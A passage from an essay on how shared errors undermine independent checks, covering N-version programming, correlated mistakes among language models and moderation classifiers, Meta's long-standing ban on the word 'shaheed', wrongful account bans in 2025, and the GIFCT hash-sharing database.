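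A mistake in the specification would have been worse, because all 27 programmers would have followed it. This experiment could not have exposed such a mistake, because the wrong outputs would have matched those of a reference program built to the same requirements.

Proponents of N-version programming, chiefly Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and his former students, argued that the students in the experiment had worked too casually, that 200 tests were too few and that the task was too small. They also pointed to a UCLA study with stricter methods, which had found very few identical faults. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, nearly five years after first presenting the experiment. They replied that their programs had failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure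 rates. They also said that the UCLA study had counted identical faults without testing whether failures coincided more often than chance would predict, although two quite different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. A NASA project with 20 versions, whose researchers included one of the critics, also found that failures were not independent.

The remaining objection is that all these experiments used students, and professionals might share fewer mistakes, or more. Knight and Leveson mention a participant with over ten years' experience whose failures coincided with those of a student with none. They claimed only that failures were not independent for this one problem.

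Knight and Leveson did not conclude that separate versions are useless. According to the figures in their reply, a single version failed about 700 times in a million on average, while a majority vote among three versions failed about 40 times. If the versions had failed independently, the vote would have failed about once. Voting among separately written versions was therefore a large improvement, cutting failures to roughly a seventeenth, but an engineer who had assumed independence would have underestimated the remaining risk by a factor of nearly 40.

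The dispute also showed how a shared specification can make separately written programs alike. Knight and Leveson's specification covered only what the program had to do, while the UCLA study's 64-page specification set out which algorithms, variables and data structures to use. The UCLA researchers themselves noted that programmers had generally worked through its diagrams from top to bottom, and that part of it left too little room for different solutions. Knight and Leveson considered the resulting designs practically identical.

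Detailed moderation guidance could have a similar effect. If ten teams each build a classifier from the same guidance, the classifiers can differ in how well they recognise sarcasm or slang, but they will all inherit the guidance's mistakes.

### AI models often choose the same wrong answer

Language models from different companies are in some ways like Knight and Leveson's programmers. Separate teams build them, but with overlapping training data and similar methods. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on one leaderboard to some 14,000 multiple-choice exam questions. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and usually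 ten options per question, the figure was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent by chance.

When two models both got a question wrong, they were more likely to give the same wrong answer if they came from the same company or had the same architecture. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for company and, where they knew it, architecture. This makes one leading model less useful for checking another. In one extreme case, a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

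Shared errors can also mislead people who test models. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for grading others. This overrated models weaker than the one that supplied the key, because their mistakes counted as correct whenever they matched its mistakes. It also underrated stronger models, which lost marks for correct answers where the key was wrong. A developer that uses one model to grade another's refusals could have the same problem.

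Adding more AI judges to a panel helps less than one might expect. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports on a panel of nine whose errors had an average pairwise correlation of 0.39. Under a standard formula, k judges whose errors have correlation r are equivalent to k / (1 + (k − 1)r) independent votes, which gives about 2.2 for this panel. Even an unlimited number of judges with this correlation would be equivalent to less than 2.6 votes. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, about 5 per cent of the total, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. In about half of those mistaken verdicts, the judges saw a contradiction that was not there.

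Models' forecasting errors look even more alike at first sight. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all since superseded, to forecast 568 yes-or-no questions from the prediction site Metaculus. Correlations between pairs of models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. Spiro compares these with the 0.1 to 0.3 that earlier research found among human forecasters.

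But these correlations shouldn't be compared with zero, because errors can be correlated even when the forecasts are unrelated. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no, so two forecasters' errors on a question contain the same outcome. If two people independently picked random forecasts between 40 and 60 per cent, on questions of which half turn out yes, their errors would have a correlation of about 0.99. A correlation of 0.77 therefore doesn't by itself show that the three models reason alike.

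All three models overestimated the chance of a yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a common fault. Averaging their forecasts would not remove this bias. Spiro also found that human forecasts from before ChatGPT's release erred in a similar pattern across subjects, which suggests that the models may have picked up their bias from people. This evidence is weak because the comparison covers only five subject categories. If the bias did come from people, a human reviewer could share some of the bias that the review should catch.

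### A different model family is not always a better check

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) found that pairing models from different families, instead of the same family, did not consistently reduce how often both accepted the same false claim. The study covered 15 open-weight models from five families. It used simple classifiers, trained on each model's internal activity, to tell whether the model treated a claim as true. With one type of classifier, pairing across families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another type, that share rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent.

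The gain was small because joint misses depend on each model's error rate as well as on the correlation between their errors. A second model that errs differently but more often may catch no more of the first one's mistakes. The share of false claims accepted by both models ranged from 0.5 to 29 per cent across pairs, so a buyer would learn more by testing a particular pair than by checking that two different companies made them.

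Such a test normally requires someone to know the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues devised a partial substitute that uses pairs of opposite claims. For instance, a researcher can ask a model whether 61 is less than 72 and, separately, whether it is more. If the model accepts both claims, it must be wrong about one, and the researcher doesn't need to know which. Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in ten. If they also both accept the true claim in six of those ten, the contradictions show a shared error rate of at least 6 per cent. The method misses the other four shared errors because both models reject the true claim in those pairs, so neither contradicts itself.

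On three of the datasets, which tested reading comprehension, logical inference and the tone of film reviews, between 8 and 37 per cent of what a typical pair of models agreed on was false, judging by their written answers. Contradictions alone could prove only 2 to 11 per cent false. Gorbett and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions, no analysis of unlabelled answers can show how many consistent errors two models share. An error in a safety rule is likely to be consistent. For example, two classifiers that have learned to treat mourning as praise will both label an obituary forbidden and answer "no" when asked whether it is allowed. Someone has to supply the right answer from outside to find the error.

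### The dispute over the baseline

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that much of the apparent similarity between AI models could arise because some questions are harder than others, just as two students can both fail the hardest question in an exam without copying from each other. Garg was also one of the researchers who produced the 60 per cent figure.

Suppose half the questions in a test are easy and half are hard. Two models each get 90 per cent of the easy ones and 10 per cent of the hard ones right, and their errors are otherwise independent. Each model is wrong half the time overall. Both will be wrong on 41 per cent of the questions, compared with the 25 per cent a researcher would expect from overall accuracy alone. The difference in difficulty between the questions accounts for the whole excess.

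Jo and colleagues reanalysed the two leaderboards with a method from exam design that estimates how able each model is and how hard each question is. Most of the excess correlation shrank, and some of it became slightly negative. However, their second experiment suggested that this method can miss the similarity in a sample of very similar models. When they analysed only OpenAI's models on one leaderboard, the models hardly seemed correlated, and the correlation appeared only as they added models from other companies. The method infers difficulty from the models' own results, so when every model in the sample gets a question wrong, the question simply counts as hard.

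Jo and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any amount of agreement. They recommend that researchers decide in advance what kinds of agreement to regard as normal, use a varied set of models and check whether the result holds under several reasonable baselines. They could not determine whether the models on the first leaderboard, the source of the 60 per cent figure, were unduly alike. On the second leaderboard, models clustered more closely by developer than by what they were good at, and Jo and colleagues conclude that there is some monoculture among them.

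In moderation, the difficulty of a case depends on who is judging it. If every classifier misreads a set of posts in Amharic, an analysis that compares only classifiers would count those posts as hard, though an Amharic speaker might understand them immediately. It could then attribute the errors to difficulty when the cause is a gap in training that the classifiers share.

The baseline makes no difference to the person whose post disappears everywhere. Knight and Leveson took this practical view of their programs and cared whether two versions failed on the same input, not why. The cause matters when someone has to choose a remedy. If two models fail together because they learned from the same data, a model with different training may help. If a case is hard for every model, a company will need better models or people with the relevant knowledge.

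In *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, Gorecki and Hardt (2025) gave 50 language models six prediction tasks, with four wordings of the prompt. The models were similar, but they rarely all rejected the same person, and just rewording the prompt for one model produced some variety.

A hiring simulation by Kim and colleagues may seem to conflict with this, but its count of rejected applicants does not measure shared error. Each firm picked a model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. Even with 20 firms, about a fifth of the applicants got no interview anywhere, against 0.3 per cent if the firms had ranked people at random. That fifth includes applicants whom the models rejected correctly. All the firms were filling the same job, so 20 excellent recruiters would also have turned down the same unsuitable people.

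### From wrong answers to wrong rules

Exam questions and forecasts have answers that do not depend on a company's policy, so a model gets them wrong because it lacks knowledge or reasons badly. A chatbot that refuses a legitimate medical question may be able to answer it but be following a bad rule. Correlations between models' errors on exams and forecasts therefore do not show how often two companies' safety rules fail together.

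Exam results are more relevant to enforcement than to rule-setting. To apply a rule about insults, a classifier has to interpret slang correctly, which takes much the same kind of knowledge as exams test. If leading models share gaps in that knowledge, classifiers built on them could make the same mistakes even under different rules.

Studies of moderation have found plenty of disagreement between systems. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) ran more than 1.3 million sentences through seven systems from OpenAI, Mistral, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Google. They generated the sentences from templates, pairing each insult or call to action with each of 125 target groups. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score for hateful sentences ranged from 0.51 for Google's Perspective API to 0.94 for Mistral's moderation service. For the same sentences about "woke people", Mistral's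 service averaged 0.94 and OpenAI's averaged 0.42.

OpenAI's service appeared to flag anything above 0.40 and Mistral's anything above 0.63, so a score of 0.5 would count as hate speech for OpenAI's service but not for Mistral's. Different scores can also lead to the same decision, so comparing scores alone can exaggerate or conceal disagreement.

Some differences were too large for thresholds to explain. Mistral's service scored positive sentences about Ku Klux Klan members above 0.99, while OpenAI's scored them 0.03. Claude scored friendly sentences containing a slur against Black people between 0.86 and 1.00, while OpenAI's service scored them between 0.02 and 0.14. Mistral's service seems to have reacted to the name of the group and Claude to the slur, while OpenAI's relied more on the tone of the whole sentence.

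Fasching and Lelkes gave the general-purpose models no definition of hate speech because they wanted to see each system's own. Their results therefore reflect differences between rules as well as differences in accuracy. A platform that bans praise for hate groups would remove a compliment to the Klan, while one that bans only attacks on people would not. The study is good evidence that separate developers set different boundaries for hate speech, at least for artificial sentences in English. It cannot show how often they make the same mistakes, because it has no agreed standard for what counts as a mistake.

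The systems disagreed least about groups defined by sexual orientation, gender and race, and most about groups defined by education, class or special interests. A likely reason is that anti-discrimination law and company policies have long named the first kind of group, so developers start from similar texts, like programmers who share a specification.

### The same policy, read differently

*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) compares how several models apply the moderation policy of the social network Bluesky. Llama 4, a general-purpose model from Meta, followed the policy on rude posts. Llama Guard, a safety filter from the same family, often classed targeted insults and profanity as safe, even though the policy defined them as rude. It also let through nudity that it did not consider explicit. Here the disagreement does reveal an error, because the models' answers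 can be checked against the policy. Although the two models were related and had the same instructions, they made different mistakes, perhaps because Llama Guard's specialised training outweighed the policy.

*Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) found that models shared some errors but not others. Under one criterion, all the models flagged too much, apparently because they overreacted to surface features of the text. Under two criteria that depended on a writer's intent or on actionable content, they all missed many unsafe posts in a collection of public online comments. In a collection of chatbot conversations, GPT-5.2 and two open models flagged too much under the same two criteria, while Gemini 2.5 Pro missed more. Whether a second model corrects the first can therefore depend on the rule and the kind of text.

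Published error rates also do not show whether two filters miss the same items. *Safety-Flag* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5 per cent of harmful items and ShieldGemma, Google's filter, missed 50.2 per cent, partly because some items fell outside the filters' documented categories. If their errors were independent, about 17 per cent of harmful items would get past both. But the same rates are equally compatible with no overlap, and with ShieldGemma missing everything that Llama Guard 3 missed. A platform considering both would need to know which items each one missed. *Safety-Flag* also reports a useful disagreement in which two general-purpose models flagged a statement that disabled children should not be allowed in public schools, while a third let it through, probably because it contained no slur.

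Safety filters built on similar definitions of harm may make similar judgements. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) measured agreement between three filters using kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement. MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard, whose training used lists of harms from the same academic tradition, reached 0.60, while Llama Guard agreed less with either. MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard also each had a kappa of about 0.50 with a simple list of blocked words, which suggests that both react partly to vocabulary. Such filters could agree with each other and still misjudge a community that uses a slur about itself.

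Frequent disagreement does not rule out shared blind spots. Services could differ widely over the Klan or "woke people" and still all fail on coded hate speech and counter-speech, as the five in *Lost in Moderation* did. Measuring agreement is therefore useful only within particular classes of cases.

None of these experiments changed only who wrote the rule. Fasching and Lelkes compared products that differ in their rules, training data and design, while the studies with a fixed policy treated that policy as correct. In a more direct test, several groups, including people whom the rule affects, would each write a rule for the same stated purpose. Engineers would build a classifier from each rule by the same method, and people who understand the posts would label the test cases. Knight and Leveson's results are a reason to expect some overlap in the errors, but they don't show how much there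 would be between a policy team in California and, for example, a group of Arabic-speaking users.

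## How long have wrong rules lasted on large platforms, and who noticed?

Experiments can show how often mistakes overlap, but not how long a real one lasts inside a company. Outsiders can only learn that from dated records of what the company knew, which companies seldom publish. The fullest set concerns the Arabic word "shaheed" on Facebook and Instagram. Meta asked its Oversight Board for advice about the word, and both published their documents.

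### An English example in Arabic

Meta keeps an unpublished list of dangerous organisations and individuals. It draws partly on United States government lists of terrorists and drug traffickers, and also covers hate groups, criminal organisations and people who commit mass attacks. Until December 2023 Meta banned users from praising anyone in the list's top tier. Its public rules included an example of praise, a sentence calling Timothy McVeigh, the Oklahoma City bomber, a martyr. The Arabic version used the same example and translated "martyr" as "shaheed". In internal guidance, Meta told reviewers always to treat "shaheed" as praise when a user applied it to a listed person.

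"Shaheed" and "martyr" do not mean the same thing, as Meta (2023) acknowledged in its request to the Board. People use "shaheed" for soldiers killed in battle, but also for people who die in accidents and, in some communities, for almost anyone who dies young. Reporters in Pakistan use the word for listed people whose views they do not share. New Zealand's government used the plural, "shuhada", for the victims of the Christchurch mosque shootings.

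Meta normally lets people report on, condemn or neutrally discuss the individuals it designates as dangerous, but it withheld these exceptions from posts that called them "shaheed". The Oversight Board's eventual opinion, *Referring to Designated Dangerous Individuals as "Shaheed"*, gives examples of posts that Meta would remove. In one, a resident complains about the state of a local road named after a designated person. In another, a human rights defender condemns a government for executing a designated person without trial. A news outlet could use the word only when quoting someone else. Each removal also brought a "severe strike", which moves an account towards suspension faster than an ordinary strike does.

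Meta told the Oversight Board that "shaheed" probably led to more removals than any other word or phrase on its platforms. It based this on reports from its policy experts and reviewers, not a statistical analysis. It had firmer evidence that, among posts reviewed between November 2021 and January 2022, the word was the largest single category of removals under its policy on dangerous organisations. Neither Meta nor the Board published a count. The Board later said that millions of users had unfairly lost content, but outsiders cannot check that figure.

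Some of the praise that the rule was meant to stop still stayed online. Cohen Montemayor (2023), in *Policy Advisory Opinion 2023-01*, reports that CyberWell, a group that monitors antisemitism online, vetted 300 Facebook items that its software had flagged. Some of them combined the word with praise for listed people. The sample shows that Meta could over-enforce and under-enforce the same rule at once, but not how common such posts were, because CyberWell had searched for them. CyberWell concluded that the policy should be stricter.

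### Meta knew by 2020

Users and Arabic-speaking reviewers presumably noticed the problem first, but the earliest date in the published papers is spring 2020, when Meta began to reconsider the ban. Its staff consulted 44 outside people and organisations, including linguists, scholars of Islam, counterterrorism experts and journalists. They learned that the word's meaning depended heavily on who used it and about whom, and they found no concrete data linking such posts to violence.

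Meta found three court cases, in Denmark, Israel and the United States, that connected the word "shaheed" with terrorist offences. These are weak support for the ban because in two of them a man had written in a private message that he wanted to die a "shaheed", which is different from applying the word to a dead person on a list.

The review produced two alternatives. Under the first, Meta would allow the word only in a recognised context such as news or academic debate, and only if the post contained no other praise and no "signal of violence", such as a picture of a weapon. Under the second, it would allow the word unless the post contained other praise or such a signal. Meta adopted neither. The Board's opinion gives two explanations, a lack of consensus within the company in its summary and disagreement among the people Meta consulted in a later passage. Meta wrote in its request that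 both options had considerable drawbacks.

Cost is a poor explanation for the delay. The first alternative would have been expensive, because reviewers and classifiers would have had to recognise each permitted context, but Meta expected the second to need no significant training or engineering work. Its stated concerns about the second were that people might think the company was putting free expression ahead of safety, and that victims of terrorism might object.

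The two kinds of mistake also had different consequences for Meta. Critics could screenshot a post glorifying a killer if Meta left it up, but hardly anyone beyond the user would find out if it removed a complaint about a road. This difference in incentives is probably the best explanation for why Meta kept the rule despite knowing about the problem.

A minority of the Board's members wanted to keep the ban or adopt the first alternative. Some stressed that terrorist groups do use the word to glorify killers, which can help them recruit more. Others thought that without good data on either the harm or the over-enforcement, Meta should err on the side of safety.

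Meta's accuracy checks could not have settled the argument, because they also relied on the guidance being correct. In two earlier cases, the Board had asked Meta to publish error rates by language, and Meta had declined. The Board then asked in its opinion for classifier results comparable across languages or regions. Meta's *PAO on the treatment of the term "shaheed" (شهيد)* (2024) replied that the company did not intend to collect and share them.

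Outsiders had been complaining for years. The broadcaster NDTV noted that a study Meta commissioned had found an "adverse human rights impact" on Palestinians and other Arabic speakers. In April 2023 the digital-rights group EFF and a European partner told the Board that automated removal of such words violated Arabic speakers' right to non-discrimination. *Comment on Meta's Approach to the Term "Shaheed"* (Ahmad, Allen and colleagues, 2023) also argued that the rule undermined free expression. By then both Meta and its critics knew about the error, but only Meta could change the rule.

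### How the correction came about

Meta sent its request to the Board on 8 February 2023. Of the 101 public comments the Board received, 72 came from the United States and Canada and 15 from the Middle East and North Africa. That imbalance is striking for a consultation about an Arabic word, although some of the North American groups may have spoken for Arabic-speaking communities.

The Board was finishing its opinion when Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, and it delayed publication to see whether its advice would hold up in the war that followed. Researchers working for the Board examined more than 12,000 public posts containing the word and found only two that supported Hamas. Nearly all the others described Palestinian casualties without mentioning any listed group or person. The researchers could not see posts that Meta had removed, so the true number of supportive posts was probably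 higher. Meta, which could see them, told the Board that the war had not changed how people used the word.

On 26 March 2024 the Board advised Meta to end the ban. It recommended removing a post that called a listed person "shaheed" only if the post broke another rule or contained one of three signals of violence: a picture of a weapon, a statement of intent or a call to use or carry one, or a reference to an attack on Meta's list. Even then, the Board said, Meta should leave up news reports, neutral discussion and condemnation. Meta had proposed six signals, including any military language, but the Board thought several were too broad.

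Meta then tested the shorter list on real posts from countries where people often use the word. On 2 July 2024 it reported that the three signals caught the most potentially harmful content, and promised to adopt them. Meta didn't tell the Board until October that it had finished rewriting its reviewers' guidance, although the change is sometimes dated to July.

| Stage | Dates | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
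| Meta reviews the ban and keeps it | Spring 2020 to February 2023 | Almost three years |
| The Oversight Board considers it | February 2023 to March 2024 | Over thirteen months |
| Meta tests and adopts new guidance | March to October 2024 | Over six months |

The correction therefore took about four and a half years from the start of Meta's own review, and longer from the first wrongful removal, whose date nobody has published. Meta tested the three signals within a few months of the Board's opinion, and could presumably have done something similar in 2020.

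Meta has taken even longer to update its public rules. In its report on the second half of 2025, the company said it was still finalising the new wording, more than a year after it had changed the guidance. The Lebanese digital-rights group SMEX called Meta's response to the Board "far from satisfying", partly because the list of dangerous people remains secret. Journalists therefore cannot check which names could lead to a severe strike.

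Centralisation helps explain why the error was so widespread. Meta based a global rule on a single English word and applied it to Arabic speakers on both Facebook and Instagram. People writing a rule for their own Arabic-speaking community would have been less likely to treat "shaheed" and "martyr" as equivalent, though they might have banned the word for political reasons. Centralisation does less to explain why the rule lasted three years after Meta began its review, because staff at headquarters had the relevant knowledge by then.

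### What the 19.5 per cent increase measures

After the change, the Board's data team compared March to August 2024 with October 2024 to April 2025. The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) shows that the daily number of posts that contained "shaheed" and had more than 50,000 views rose by 19.5 per cent. Meta's *Expanding Free Expression Across Cultural and Civic Discourse* (2025) cites the same figure as the impact of the new policy.

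The team collected 31,498 widely seen posts. If the posts cover every day of both periods, the average rose from about 72 a day to about 86. That increase is small for platforms with billions of users. One would expect it if news outlets and other large pages had stopped losing posts, or had stopped avoiding the word.

But the comparison has no control group, and some of the increase might have happened under the old rule. In autumn 2024 Israel's war spread to Lebanon, and Israel killed the leaders of Hezbollah and Hamas. People are likely to use the word more when prominent listed people die. Meta also loosened its moderation more generally in January 2025 (Meta, *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025*, 2025), which affected the last four months of the second period.

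The figure covers every use of the word, including the many that were always allowed because they did not refer to a listed person. It leaves out posts with fewer than 50,000 views, so it would miss most family obituaries and complaints about roads. It also does not distinguish news reports from tributes to terrorists, so it cannot show whether harmful posts increased too.

Meta could measure the effect more directly by applying the old and new guidance to the same sample of posts, including removed ones, and counting how many decisions changed. Its 2024 test was a step in that direction, but Meta published only a sentence or two about the results.

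### The wrongful bans of 2025

Reviewers could follow the guidance on "shaheed" exactly and still remove harmless posts. In 2025 many users complained of a different failure, in which Meta accused them of breaking a rule they had not broken.

The BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police* reported that tens of thousands of people had complained over several months that Meta had wrongly banned them from Instagram or Facebook, often for alleged child sexual exploitation. More than 500 contacted the BBC, and over 36,000 signed a petition. People whom Meta had banned correctly could also complain, so these numbers do not show how many bans were wrong, and the bans Meta reversed are better evidence of mistakes.

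Instagram suspended a 21-year-old woman in Texas, whom the BBC called Lucia, for just over two weeks without telling her which post was at fault. She guessed that software had mistaken her and a friend of the same age, photographed in bikini tops, for children. Meta restored her account, with no explanation, about seven hours after the BBC raised the case with its press office. Yassmine Boussihmed, who runs a dress shop in the Netherlands, lost an account with more than 5,000 followers in April under a different rule, on "account integrity". She also got it back after the BBC sent questions.

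Press attention did not always help. A former teacher in London, whom the BBC calls Ryan, lost his Instagram account in May. He appealed for a month, and the BBC understands that a human moderator then confirmed the ban. In late July Instagram restored the account and apologised, telling him he had done nothing wrong. Hours after the BBC asked Meta about his case, the company banned him from Instagram again and, for the first time, from Facebook. Two days later it restored his Facebook account but not his Instagram account.

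Meta acknowledged in June that it had wrongly banned some Facebook Groups, but denied that there was a wider problem. Users blamed AI for the bans and the handling of appeals, and said that they could reach a person only by paying for a subscription. Meta did not comment on that or on the individual cases. The BBC understands that a person upheld Ryan's ban, which would mean that software was not the only cause.

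All this looks like a failure of enforcement. Hardly anyone objects to a ban on the sexual exploitation of children, and Instagram's apology to Ryan meant he had not broken its rule. Meta amended its child exploitation policy three times that year, but no earlier than 17 July, so the new wording cannot explain the bans in April and May.

Meta may still have made a rule-setting mistake that the public couldn't see, for example by lowering the score at which its software suspends an account. The company said in July that it had removed 635,000 accounts over sexualised comments and images relating to children. If 2 per cent of those removals were mistaken, it falsely accused the owners of 12,700 accounts. Nobody outside Meta knows the real share, or whether the company changed the threshold.

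The banned users noticed the problem immediately. Those the BBC interviewed waited between 12 days and several months for a correction, and Meta has not said whether it found or fixed a common cause. In August 2025, however, the company reported that it had cut enforcement mistakes in the United States by more than 75 per cent since January. Wrongful bans could still have been rising, because most of the decisions counted are about posts rather than accounts.

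A company can catch a sudden jump in errors by itself more easily than a small, steady number of false accusations, because the jump shows up in its figures and the steady errors may not. Meta, for example, disclosed that a bug in the last quarter of 2025 more than doubled its wrongful removals for what it called a very brief period.

Incentives and a shortage of human attention explain the slow corrections better than centralisation does. A missed abuser can harm a child and expose the company to lawsuits, whereas a wrongful ban loses it one user. A journalist's question gives the company more reason to correct a ban, but only for the person in the story. If many people had written the rule, the same overloaded appeals process would still have failed wrongly banned users.

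Centralisation made each mistake more harmful. Duncan Edmonstone, who has advanced lung cancer, lost access to private Facebook groups of fellow patients for 12 days after Meta accused him of breaking its cybersecurity rules. He could not simply move to another service, because the patients who advised him were on Facebook. The Oversight Board has since agreed to examine, for the first time, how Meta disables accounts.

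### Languages that headquarters understands poorly

Arabic speakers had advantages that speakers of smaller languages lack. Large advocacy groups took up their complaint, and Meta's own reviewers confirmed it. The correction still took years. In other languages, an error may affect fewer people, and fewer of them may know where to complain.

Posts can be wrongly removed even when the rule permits them, as an Urdu case shows. Meta removed a post in which a popular Urdu-language newspaper in India reported the Taliban's plans for educating women and girls. Meta's policy permitted news reporting about listed groups, but the company treated the report as praise. The Oversight Board overturned the removal and told Meta to check how accurately reviewers applied the exception for reporting. It also asked Meta to add reviewers, in every language, to the system that rechecks likely mistakes.

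More Urdu reviewers might well have saved the newspaper's post, but more Arabic reviewers would not have saved the complaint about the road, because their instructions were to remove it even if they understood it. Staffing and rule-setting problems therefore need separate remedies, though they can interact, since clearer guidance is easier for a small team to apply. In the Urdu case, the Board also found fault with the guidance and advised Meta to narrow its definition of praise.

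Similar errors kept emerging one case at a time. The Board reversed, or prompted Meta to reverse, removals of posts about the anti-colonial leader Amílcar Cabral, girls' education in Afghanistan and hostages taken from Israel. Meta had treated all of these posts as praise for dangerous people. The subjects have little in common, which suggests that reviewers and software were reacting to the names in the posts rather than to what people had written about them.

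Complaints are an unreliable guide to where such errors occur. In 2024, 58 per cent of the cases that people submitted to the Board came from the United States, Canada and Europe. Central and South Asia, home to about a quarter of the world's population, accounted for 7 per cent, the Middle East and North Africa for 6 per cent and sub-Saharan Africa for 3 per cent. Part of the gap reflects how many people in each region use Meta's services, but Meta seems unlikely to make most of its mistakes in the regions whose languages it knows best. A company that looked for errors where complaints were most common would probably neglect the places with the fewest reviewers.

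Meta also learns from distant users through its Trusted Partners, a network of charities and researchers from 113 countries who can report harmful posts and difficult cases directly. After the Board criticised slow replies in a case about gang violence in Haiti, Meta raised the share of reports it resolved within five days from 69 per cent in mid-2022 to 81 per cent in mid-2024, while handling four times as much content. This is an improvement, but almost a fifth of reports still took more than five days, which is already a long time in a crisis.

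In 2024 Meta also audited its lists of banned slurs for 22 countries that were holding elections. The meaning of slang changes, so a central list goes out of date unless someone who speaks the language checks it. In a country with no election and little press coverage, an outdated entry could stay on the list much longer.

### More software, fewer reviewers

Meta plans to rely more on AI and less on moderators at outside firms to enforce its rules, a founding member of the Oversight Board writes in the Just Security essay *AI Needs Accountability. We Can't Rely on Companies and Governments Alone*. The writer accepts that only software can cope with billions of posts a day, but doubts that it understands culture, humour and political criticism well enough, especially in languages with little training data, and warns that existing inequalities between languages could grow.

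Better software could also make fairer rules more practical. Meta hesitated over exceptions for "shaheed" partly because reviewers working quickly would struggle to tell whether a photograph of a listed man with a gun was part of a news report or a tribute. An AI model that can analyse the whole post, including its picture and caption, might make that distinction more consistently. Even a mediocre model could be an improvement in languages for which Meta has no moderators.

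Meta risks losing a source of information. It believed that "shaheed" caused more removals than any other word, based on reports from its policy experts and reviewers. It also sends reviewers the posts that its software handles badly. With fewer reviewers, it would have fewer corrections to learn from and fewer people who could notice that a rule was producing absurd results.

Much depends on which reviewers Meta keeps. A small group who speak the relevant languages could check samples of the software's decisions, if they were free to question the guidance as well as apply it.

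## What happens when companies pool their safety rules?

Once Meta decided to change its guidance on "shaheed", it needed nobody else's agreement. A mistake that several companies share can be harder to correct, because the company that made it may not know which others have acted on it. The best-known shared system for identifying terrorist material is the hash-sharing database of the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded in 2017.

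### How the database works

Suppose a YouTube moderator finds a video of an Islamic State fighter killing a prisoner. Software turns the video into a hash, a numerical fingerprint that can't be used to recreate the video. If the video fits GIFCT's taxonomy, its guide to what belongs in the database, YouTube adds the hash to the database and labels it by type of content. YouTube shares nothing about the user who posted the video.

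A week later, someone uploads the same video to Vimeo. Vimeo's software hashes the upload, finds the match and flags the video for a person to review. If the reviewer confirms the match, Vimeo applies its own policy. It might delete the video, or keep it because the uploader is a news organisation. GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* states that adding a hash does not by itself remove anything from another member's platform.

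At the end of 2025 GIFCT had 39 members, with more than five billion monthly users between them. Not all of them use the database. GIFCT names 23 services that have connected to it or are doing so, counting Facebook and Instagram separately. The database held about 2.4 million hashes for some 408,000 distinct items, including 329,000 images and 79,000 videos. That is about six hashes per item, presumably because people crop, compress and re-edit the same material. The total grew by about 123,500 hashes during the year, but GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2024* had already reported 408,000 distinct items, so most of the new hashes were probably further versions of known items.

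At first the database covered only groups on the United Nations sanctions list for al-Qaeda and Islamic State. In 2019 GIFCT added attackers' footage, and later their manifestos and branded propaganda. About 92 per cent of hashes are now labelled by type of behaviour. Of these, 76 per cent are labelled as glorifying terrorist acts, 16 per cent as graphic violence, 6 per cent as recruitment or instruction and 2 per cent as credible threats. The share for glorification was 85.5 per cent in 2019, according to Just Security's *Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism's 'Transparency Report' Raises More Questions*. GIFCT's definition at the time included content that "praises" or "condones" an attack, and Meta's troubles with "shaheed" show how easily companies can misjudge praise.

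### The content cartel argument

Douek (2020) argues in *The Rise of Content Cartels* that cooperation between platforms on content moderation can be as troubling as a monopoly. She uses "content cartel" to mean an arrangement in which platforms work together to remove material or people without adequate oversight.

Companies first pooled hashes to find images of child sexual abuse, which are comparatively easy to define and which nearly everyone agrees should come down. Mistakes still spread. In 2008, after a British watchdog added the cover of an album by the band Scorpions to its list, internet providers blocked a Wikipedia page showing the cover, and most British users could no longer edit Wikipedia. Terrorist material is harder to define, because journalists, researchers and human rights groups also share it.

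Douek mainly objects that pooling makes it harder to hold anyone responsible. A user whose video disappears from Vimeo can complain to Vimeo, but another company may have made the original judgement, and nobody outside GIFCT can find out which. Pooling can also make a decision look more authoritative than it is. After an attacker killed worshippers at two mosques in Christchurch in 2019, GIFCT's members announced that they had added over 800 hashes. Outsiders could not check whether any of these came from news reports, or how many versions of the footage the companies had missed.

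Large platforms also end up setting standards for small ones, which rarely have the staff to question a match. The public may then mistake one company's judgement for several independent judgements.

Douek thinks pooling makes sense when material is illegal and fairly easy to define, and small companies cannot build the tools to find it. When material is legal and people disagree about it, she wants each platform to write and defend its own rule. One of her examples is "glorification of terrorism", the label on roughly 70 per cent of the hashes in GIFCT's database. The label alone does not prove that the material is contestable, since a killing set to triumphant music might also count as glorification. GIFCT describes its taxonomy as limited to severe material on which members broadly agree, but someone would have to look at the items to check this.

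Douek sets four conditions for cases where companies do cooperate. Independent experts should be able to demand information. Companies should publish figures that outsiders can audit and that reward accuracy, since counting new hashes only rewards companies for adding more. A successful user appeal on one platform should correct the shared entry for all of them. Finally, the largest companies should not make all the decisions.

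### Does each member decide for itself?

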